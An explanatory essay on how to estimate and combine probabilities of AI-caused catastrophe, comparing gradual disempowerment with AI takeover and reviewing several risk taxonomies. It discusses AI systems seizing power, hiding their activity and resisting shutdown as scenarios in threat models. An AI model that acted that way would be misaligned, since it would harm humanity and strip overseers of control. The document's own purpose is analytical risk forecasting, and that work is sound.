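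The gap is larger when the competing event is more common. In a Danish study, Sørensen, Horváth-Puhó and Peacock (*An Introduction to Competing Risks in Epidemiology*) followed people who had suffered a blood clot in a vein and a comparison group from the general population. In the clot group, 48% died of causes unrelated to the heart or circulation, compared with 30% of the comparison group. Ignoring those deaths raised the estimated ten-year risk of a heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death from 23.5% to 30.7% in the clot group, but only from 20.2% to 23.2% in the comparison group. Similarly, a forecaster who thinks takeover is very likely should expect a large difference between the probability of gradual disempowerment and what that probability would be if takeover were impossible.

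The same review uses the term "semi-competing risks" for pairs in which one event can rule out the other but not the reverse. Erosion and takeover are probably such a pair, because a takeover leaves no human control to erode, but a takeover can still happen after erosion has begun. As endpoints, however, takeover and gradual disempowerment exclude each other in the model, because humanity can permanently lose control only once.

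Mowshowitz describes gradual disempowerment as the baseline "if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first," which is a statement about competing risks. In Phase 1 of his account, people have to solve alignment and prevent catastrophic misuse. In Phase 2, they have to keep control of a world in which AI is better than humans at almost everything. He calls reaching gradual disempowerment the good scenario, because humanity would have survived everything that could have gone wrong before it.

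Someone can therefore consider gradual disempowerment the default outcome and still give it a fairly low probability. Suppose humanity fails in Phase 1 in 80% of futures, and gradual disempowerment follows in 90% of the rest. Its overall probability is 18%. If better safety work cut Phase 1 failures to 40%, the probability of gradual disempowerment would triple to 54%, though Phase 2 would be no more dangerous. The total risk would fall from 98% to 94%.

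A forecaster who wants to add an estimate of this kind to one for takeover has to use the probability given that takeover doesn't happen, rather than given that it is impossible. In the two-stage model, 84% of futures have no takeover, and 6% of all futures have no takeover but end in gradual disempowerment. The conditional probability is therefore 6/84, or 7.1%. This is lower than the 8% for a world where takeover is impossible because takeover is more likely in worlds with erosion, so only 36% of the worlds without a takeover have erosion, compared with 40% of all worlds. The correct total is 16% plus 7.1% of 84%, or 22%. Using 8% instead would give 22.7%.

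The 8% also depends on the hard-to-test assumption that the worlds where a takeover happened were no more prone to gradual disempowerment than the other worlds with erosion. But the institutions that failed to stop a takeover may have been unusually weak. If 40% of those worlds would otherwise have ended in gradual disempowerment, the probability of gradual disempowerment without takeover would be 10%, and preventing takeover would cut the total by 12 points instead of 14. Austin and colleagues think that truly independent competing risks may be relatively rare in medicine, and there is little reason to expect them here.

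Competing risks can also make a danger look smaller than it is. In the Ontario data, heart failure patients who also had cancer were less likely to die of heart disease. But among patients still alive at any given time, cancer was not associated with the rate of cardiac death. Many of the cancer patients died of something else first, though their hearts were no healthier. Faster AI progress might likewise lower the probability of gradual disempowerment by making takeovers happen sooner, without making human institutions any stronger.

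A possible example comes from the 2021 survey, in which 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues suggested that respondents might have done so because they now thought other scenarios were more likely to happen first, rather than because they found a rapid rise to superintelligence less plausible.

Suppose a respondent believes that superintelligence would cause a catastrophe in 10% of futures if no other AI catastrophe came first. If other AI catastrophes come first in 10% of futures, superintelligence causes one in 10% of the remaining 90%, or 9% of all futures. Its share of all AI catastrophes, which the survey asked for, is then 9 out of 19, or 47%. If the respondent later decides that other catastrophes come first in 30% of futures, superintelligence causes one in only 7%, and its share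 falls to 7 out of 37, or 19%. The respondent's answer has dropped by more than half, even though they think superintelligence is as dangerous as before.

### Takeovers that fail

The estimates so far include the effect of erosion on takeover, but not the effect of takeover attempts on erosion. An AI system that tried to seize power and failed might frighten people into strengthening their control. If early failed attempts reduced the chance of erosion from 40% to 30%, takeover would fall from 16% to 14.5% and gradual disempowerment from 6% to 4.5%, bringing the total down from 22% to 19%.

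A failed takeover attempt could also help after erosion has begun. Suppose one occurs in a third of the worlds that have erosion but no successful takeover. In that third, people respond by taking back enough authority to lower the chance of gradual disempowerment from 20% to 5%. Gradual disempowerment then falls from 6% to 4.5%, and the total from 22% to 20.5%. This assumes that the original 20% didn't already account for failed attempts. If it did, this adjustment would count their benefit twice.

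In that case, the way people prevented takeovers would affect the risk of gradual disempowerment. If no AI system ever tried to seize power, there would be no warnings, and 8% of futures would end in gradual disempowerment. If AI systems still tried as often but people defeated every attempt, only 5% would, because failed attempts would provide warnings in half of the worlds with erosion. This benefit comes from defeating attempts that happen anyway, so it is hardly a reason to allow more of them. If even an eighth of the attempts succeeded, the additional takeovers would cancel out the gain.

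A failed takeover could also weaken human control. Governments might respond with more surveillance, setting off the cycle Kasirzadeh describes, or put other AI systems in charge of defence because people react too slowly. If these responses raised the chance of gradual disempowerment to 30% after a failed attempt, its overall probability would be 7% and the total 23%. How people responded would probably depend on how much control they still had. A government that could no longer run its hospitals or power grid without AI might understand the danger and still be unable to switch the systems off.

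## Counting by final outcome instead of by pathway

Erosion, takeovers and failed takeover attempts can all change one another's probabilities, so an estimate built pathway by pathway soon needs many numbers that nobody can measure. A forecaster can instead first estimate the probability that at least one of the final outcomes happens, and then ask which pathways would lead to it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, released by Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki in October 2026, sets out a framework of this kind.

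### Three endpoints and two branches

The framework has three endpoints. Extinction means that no member of *Homo sapiens* is alive. Irreversible collapse means that humanity has permanently lost the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilization, though people may survive. Permanent disempowerment means that people have lost meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course and any realistic way to regain it, even if they are numerous and prosperous. An existential catastrophe, E, is the union of the three:

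E = E(extinction) ∪ E(collapse) ∪ E(disempowerment).

The symbol ∪ means "or", so E happens if at least one endpoint does. A future that reaches two endpoints still counts only once.

Sienicki and Sienicki then divide E according to whether the world also suffers a civilization-scale catastrophe, C, that AI helped to cause:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E and not C).

Q is the probability of avoiding all three endpoints if C happens. Suppose a forecaster gives such a catastrophe a 20% chance and puts Q at 60%. The chance of reaching an endpoint after the catastrophe is then 40%, so the first branch is 20% × 40%, or 8%. If another 6% of futures reach an endpoint without the catastrophe, the total is 14%. The two branches can't overlap, and the formula doesn't require independence. Leaving out the second branch amounts to assuming that humanity has no chance of losing control without such a catastrophe.

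That second branch includes gradual disempowerment without a prior catastrophe, but also Christiano's bloodless takeover, in which military leaders give an order and nobody carries it out. Some gradual disempowerment also falls in the first branch. If people permanently lose all influence by 2060 and an AI-caused famine kills billions in 2080, both C and E have happened, even though the famine had nothing to do with the loss of control. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that the formula shows only that the two events occur together. So neither branch can serve as an estimate of slow or sudden failure.

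They also warn against judging a safety measure by Q alone. In the example, the 20% probability of catastrophe consists of 12 percentage points for cases where humanity recovers and 8 for cases where it doesn't. A measure that removed 9 points from the first group and 1 from the second would leave 3 and 7. Q would fall from 60% to 30%, which looks much worse, even though the risk in this branch would drop from 8% to 7%.

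### From pathways to probabilities

The framework does score pathways: misaligned AI acting on its own, harmful use by people, organizational failure, and competition. The score for misaligned AI depends on how capable and autonomous the system is, what it can access, how long it can keep operating, how well it plans, how misaligned it is, and how weak the safeguards are. The score for misuse leaves out autonomy, because a system that only follows instructions can still help someone do great harm. For the same reason, multiplying all the factors together would be a mistake, because an autonomy score of zero would make the whole risk zero.

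Sienicki and Sienicki rule out adding the four scores to get the probability of catastrophe, P(C). The scores have no common scale, and the pathways overlap, since competition can weaken safeguards and people can misuse autonomous systems. Turning the scores into a value for P(C) would take a separate probability model with its own evidence, which they don't supply. They estimate no probabilities, and suggest that researchers start with narrower ones, such as the chance that people detect a particular dangerous behaviour while they can still respond.

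### Why the chances of avoiding each endpoint can't be multiplied

Suppose that, after a catastrophe, humanity has a 90% chance of avoiding extinction, an 80% chance of avoiding irreversible collapse, and a 70% chance of avoiding permanent disempowerment. Multiplying the three gives a 50.4% chance of avoiding all of them. This is correct if the three outcomes are independent, but Sienicki and Sienicki caution that they may overlap and share causes.

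The chances of reaching the three endpoints are 10%, 20% and 30%. If no future reaches more than one, the chance of reaching at least one is 60%, and the chance of avoiding all three is 40%. If every extinction and every collapse happens in a future that also has disempowerment, the chance of reaching at least one is 30%, and the chance of avoiding all three is 70%. Without further information, the chance of avoiding all three could be anywhere from 40% to 70%.

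The definitions probably narrow this range. An extinct humanity has no civilization to rebuild and no influence to regain, so the 10% for extinction should be included in both of the other figures. A forecaster who thinks humanity's successors could carry on its civilization would have to redefine the endpoints first. Collapse and disempowerment therefore overlap by 10 to 20 percentage points. The chance of reaching at least one endpoint is 30% to 40%, and the chance of avoiding all three is 60% to 70%. The product, 50.4%, is outside that range, so it can't be right. With a 20% chance of catastrophe, the first branch comes to 6% to 8%, compared with 9.9% from multiplying.

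All three probabilities must also be conditional on the same event. A 90% chance of avoiding extinction after a global catastrophe can't be combined with a 70% chance of avoiding disempowerment after a long period of dependence on AI.

### Other ways to divide the risks

Some researchers sort AI risks by features other than the endpoint. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts them by who was responsible. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) covers only futures in which all or almost all humans are killed, and sorts those by who, if anyone, intended to kill. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Ze Shen Chin) describes six risks along seven dimensions. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) separates active from passive loss of control.

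Estimates for the categories add up to the total probability of failure only if every failure scenario belongs to exactly one category. A slow erosion followed by a seizure of power is a good test of whether the categories meet this condition.

| Scheme | Do the categories exclude each other? | Do they cover every case? | Where does erosion followed by a seizure go? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sienicki and Sienicki, by endpoint | No | Yes, for their definition of existential catastrophe | Under every endpoint it reaches |
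| Sienicki and Sienicki, with or without catastrophe | Yes | Yes, for the same definition | In one branch, if it reaches an endpoint |
| Critch and Russell | Yes | Yes, for harm to a whole society | One type, but which one can depend on the AI technology blamed |
| Critch and Tsimerman | Only with a rule about order | Yes, for the killing of nearly everyone | One category if nearly everyone is killed, otherwise none |
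| *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* | No | No | Possibly both "sudden" and "gradual" |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Yes, if any active undermining of control counts as active | Yes, for loss of control | Active, on that reading |

Critch and Russell sort harms with a series of yes-or-no questions, much like the engineers' fault trees behind the car experiment. If no unified group, such as a company or an army, is primarily accountable for the technology, the harm is "diffusion of responsibility". Otherwise, the type depends on what the creators expected or intended. The impact may have been bigger or worse than they expected, or they may have foreseen the harm and not cared. If they intended harm, the last question is whether they were acting for a state. Each question has two answers, so every harm gets exactly one of six types. Critch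 and Russell point out that covering every case doesn't make a scheme useful, since sorting harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number would also cover every case.

One of their stories, "The Production Web", resembles erosion followed by a conflict. Companies hand management to AI because their competitors do. Eventually, automated firms in materials, construction, freight and manufacturing can keep one another in business without human involvement. People already depend on these firms for basic needs by the time they agree that the firms are harmful. The worst endings are a military-level conflict with the firms, or human extinction before anyone mounts a defence. The whole story counts as diffusion of responsibility because nobody in particular built the web.

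The answer is less clear if many companies cause the erosion and one company's AI then seizes power, to the surprise of its makers. This counts as "diffusion of responsibility" if the cause is the AI that spread through the economy, but as "worse than expected" if the cause is the system that seized power. Both contributed, like the head injury and the icy path in the broken hip example. The questions have unique answers only if someone first chooses which technology they are about.

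Diffusion of responsibility can also lead to fast failures. Critch and Russell's real-world example is the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms from many companies wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes. Chin uses the same crash as a precedent for *gradual* loss of control, because the move to automated trading had taken years. Two people could classify the crash correctly under their own schemes and still put it in categories that sound like opposites.

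Chin's six risks are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. Chin doesn't intend the list to be complete and assigns no probabilities. As in Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, gradual loss of control builds up until "a critical event triggers a catastrophe". If the critical event is one AI system rapidly taking over, the case also fits sudden loss of control. Chin's example of the gradual risk, in which AI displaces workers until people can't afford to live, has no critical event, so the category seems to contain two processes.

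The seven dimensions include whether the harm was intentional, whether one AI system or several caused it, and whether it followed a linear course, but none covers whether anyone seized power. Crossing all seven would give 192 combinations, which would be mutually exclusive if every dimension had clear boundaries. But nobody could give sensible probabilities to that many combinations, and people's tendency to give each listed option some probability would probably inflate the sum.

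Critch and Tsimerman acknowledge that their five categories overlap, so they assign each scenario to the first one it matches in this order: unintentional killing, then intentional killing by states, institutions, individuals and AI itself. Like Critch's "additional 50%", this makes the probabilities safe to add. But the order affects how large each danger looks. Suppose killing by states alone has a probability of 2%, killing by AI alone 3%, and killing by both 2%. Putting states first gives 4% for states and 3% for AI, while putting AI first gives 2% for states and 5% for AI. The total is 7% either way, but the category that looks more dangerous changes from states to AI.

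Critch and Tsimerman's scheme also leaves out every future in which people lose control but survive. They even set aside extinction through falling birth rates, because nobody is killed, and they regard violent outcomes as more abrupt and so arguably more urgent.

### Active and passive loss of control

The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* calls loss of control active if AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for example by hiding what they are doing or resisting shutdown. It calls loss of control passive if people delegate important decisions to systems that are too fast or complex to oversee, or trust them so much that they stop checking. Suppose people permanently lose control through delegation, and AI systems attack twenty years later. The case is active if the classification depends on whether AI undermined control at any point, but passive if it depends on how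 control was first lost. The report doesn't specify which criterion to use.

The current edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), keeps the distinction only in a footnote. Its chapter on loss of control covers the active kind, and the footnote refers readers to a chapter on human autonomy that partly discusses scenarios similar to the passive kind. Most of that chapter is about individuals. One study it cites found that after several months of using AI, clinicians were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. The chapter mentions, as a highly speculative possibility, that such effects could accumulate across economic and political systems. A reader who took the two chapters as a complete list could easily leave out a society-wide loss of control that no AI system had tried to bring about.

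The definition of loss of control has also changed. In 2025, it meant there was "no clear path to regaining control". In 2026, it means that regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Neither definition requires the loss to be permanent, so an estimate based on either could include futures in which people recover.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* covers both passively ceding control and AI actively undermining it in a single definition. This includes the slow pathway, but anyone who wants separate estimates still has to decide which cases belong to each pathway.

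### A procedure for forecasters

A forecaster can avoid most of these problems by dividing one total instead of adding up separate dangers.

1. Fix the endpoint and the deadline. For example, the endpoint could be permanent loss of human control by 2100, with extinction and irreversible collapse included, and the date could be the point after which people can't recover.
2. Estimate the total chance of reaching that endpoint, and write it down with the reasons before considering pathways.
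3. Ask two yes-or-no questions about the futures in that total. Did AI systems seize power? Had serious erosion come first? Both terms need a test. Erosion might count as serious if governments could no longer provide basic services without AI.
4. Keep a catch-all for failures that the list doesn't describe.
5. Estimate each cell separately, add them up, and look for the cause of any difference from the total.

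The answer "no seizure" includes outcomes other than gradual disempowerment. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption by AI could cause people to lose control without AI gaining it. Kasirzadeh's perfect storm could end this way. Giving such collapses their own row helps separate them from gradual disempowerment.

Suppose the forecaster's total in step 2 is 20%, and the separate estimates are those in the first column below (all figures in percent).

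| How humanity permanently loses control | First estimate | After checking |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure after serious erosion | 8 | 8 |
| Seizure without serious erosion | 5 | 5 |
| Gradual disempowerment | 6 | 4 |
| Collapse after erosion, with nobody in control | 2 | 2 |
| Anything else | 3 | 3 |
| **Sum** | **24** | **22** |

The sum is four percentage points too high. Scaling the estimates down to total 20% would hide the reason, so the forecaster rechecks the cells. Two of the six points for gradual disempowerment are for futures in which people try to take back their authority and AI systems seize power to stop them. The forecaster had already counted these futures under seizure after erosion, and removing them from gradual disempowerment lowers the sum to 22%.

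The other two percentage points come from the collapses. The forecaster's notes from step 2 mention only AI systems taking over, and the forecaster had counted collapses as safe, so the total rises to 22%. If the notes had already covered collapse, the separate estimates might be too high because the forecaster made them one at a time, as in the heart attack experiment.

A sum that matches the total is only weak evidence that both are right. If a forecaster counted three percentage points twice and forgot another three, the sum would still match. It helps to leave a few days between the two estimates, or to have someone else make the second.

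### What the procedure can't settle

The endpoint remains vague even if the forecaster divides it carefully. Sienicki and Sienicki represent human agency as a number from 0 to 1, but give no way to measure it and no level below which it stops being meaningful. They also don't specify how influence is shared among people or which decisions people must still be able to contest. If people in another 4% of futures elect town councils while AI systems permanently control the armed forces and the economy, the total is 22% or 26%, depending on whether that counts as meaningful agency.

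Permanence is also hard to observe. People who have had no influence for fifty years might still regain it in the sixtieth. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend that anyone who measures failure to recover by a certain date report exactly that. Somebody could eventually check whether people lost control by 2100 and had not regained it by 2150, but the probability of that outcome will generally differ from the probability of permanent loss.

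Categories that work well for adding probabilities may be poor for choosing policy. The 8% for seizure after erosion could include seizures by a system that criminals stole, by one company's misaligned AI, and by a group of systems from many companies, and the same precautions wouldn't stop all three. Critch and Russell's question about responsibility is more useful here. When no single company is to blame, auditing companies one at a time could miss the danger, so Critch and Russell want an institution that can see how everyone's systems interact. Chin's dimensions also come with remedies, such as checking customers' identities to prevent deliberate misuse and mapping the interactions between AI agents.

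Overlap is harmless when the purpose is to find remedies, because one future may need several. A forecaster could use the five rows to calculate the total and separately note which measures might help in each future.
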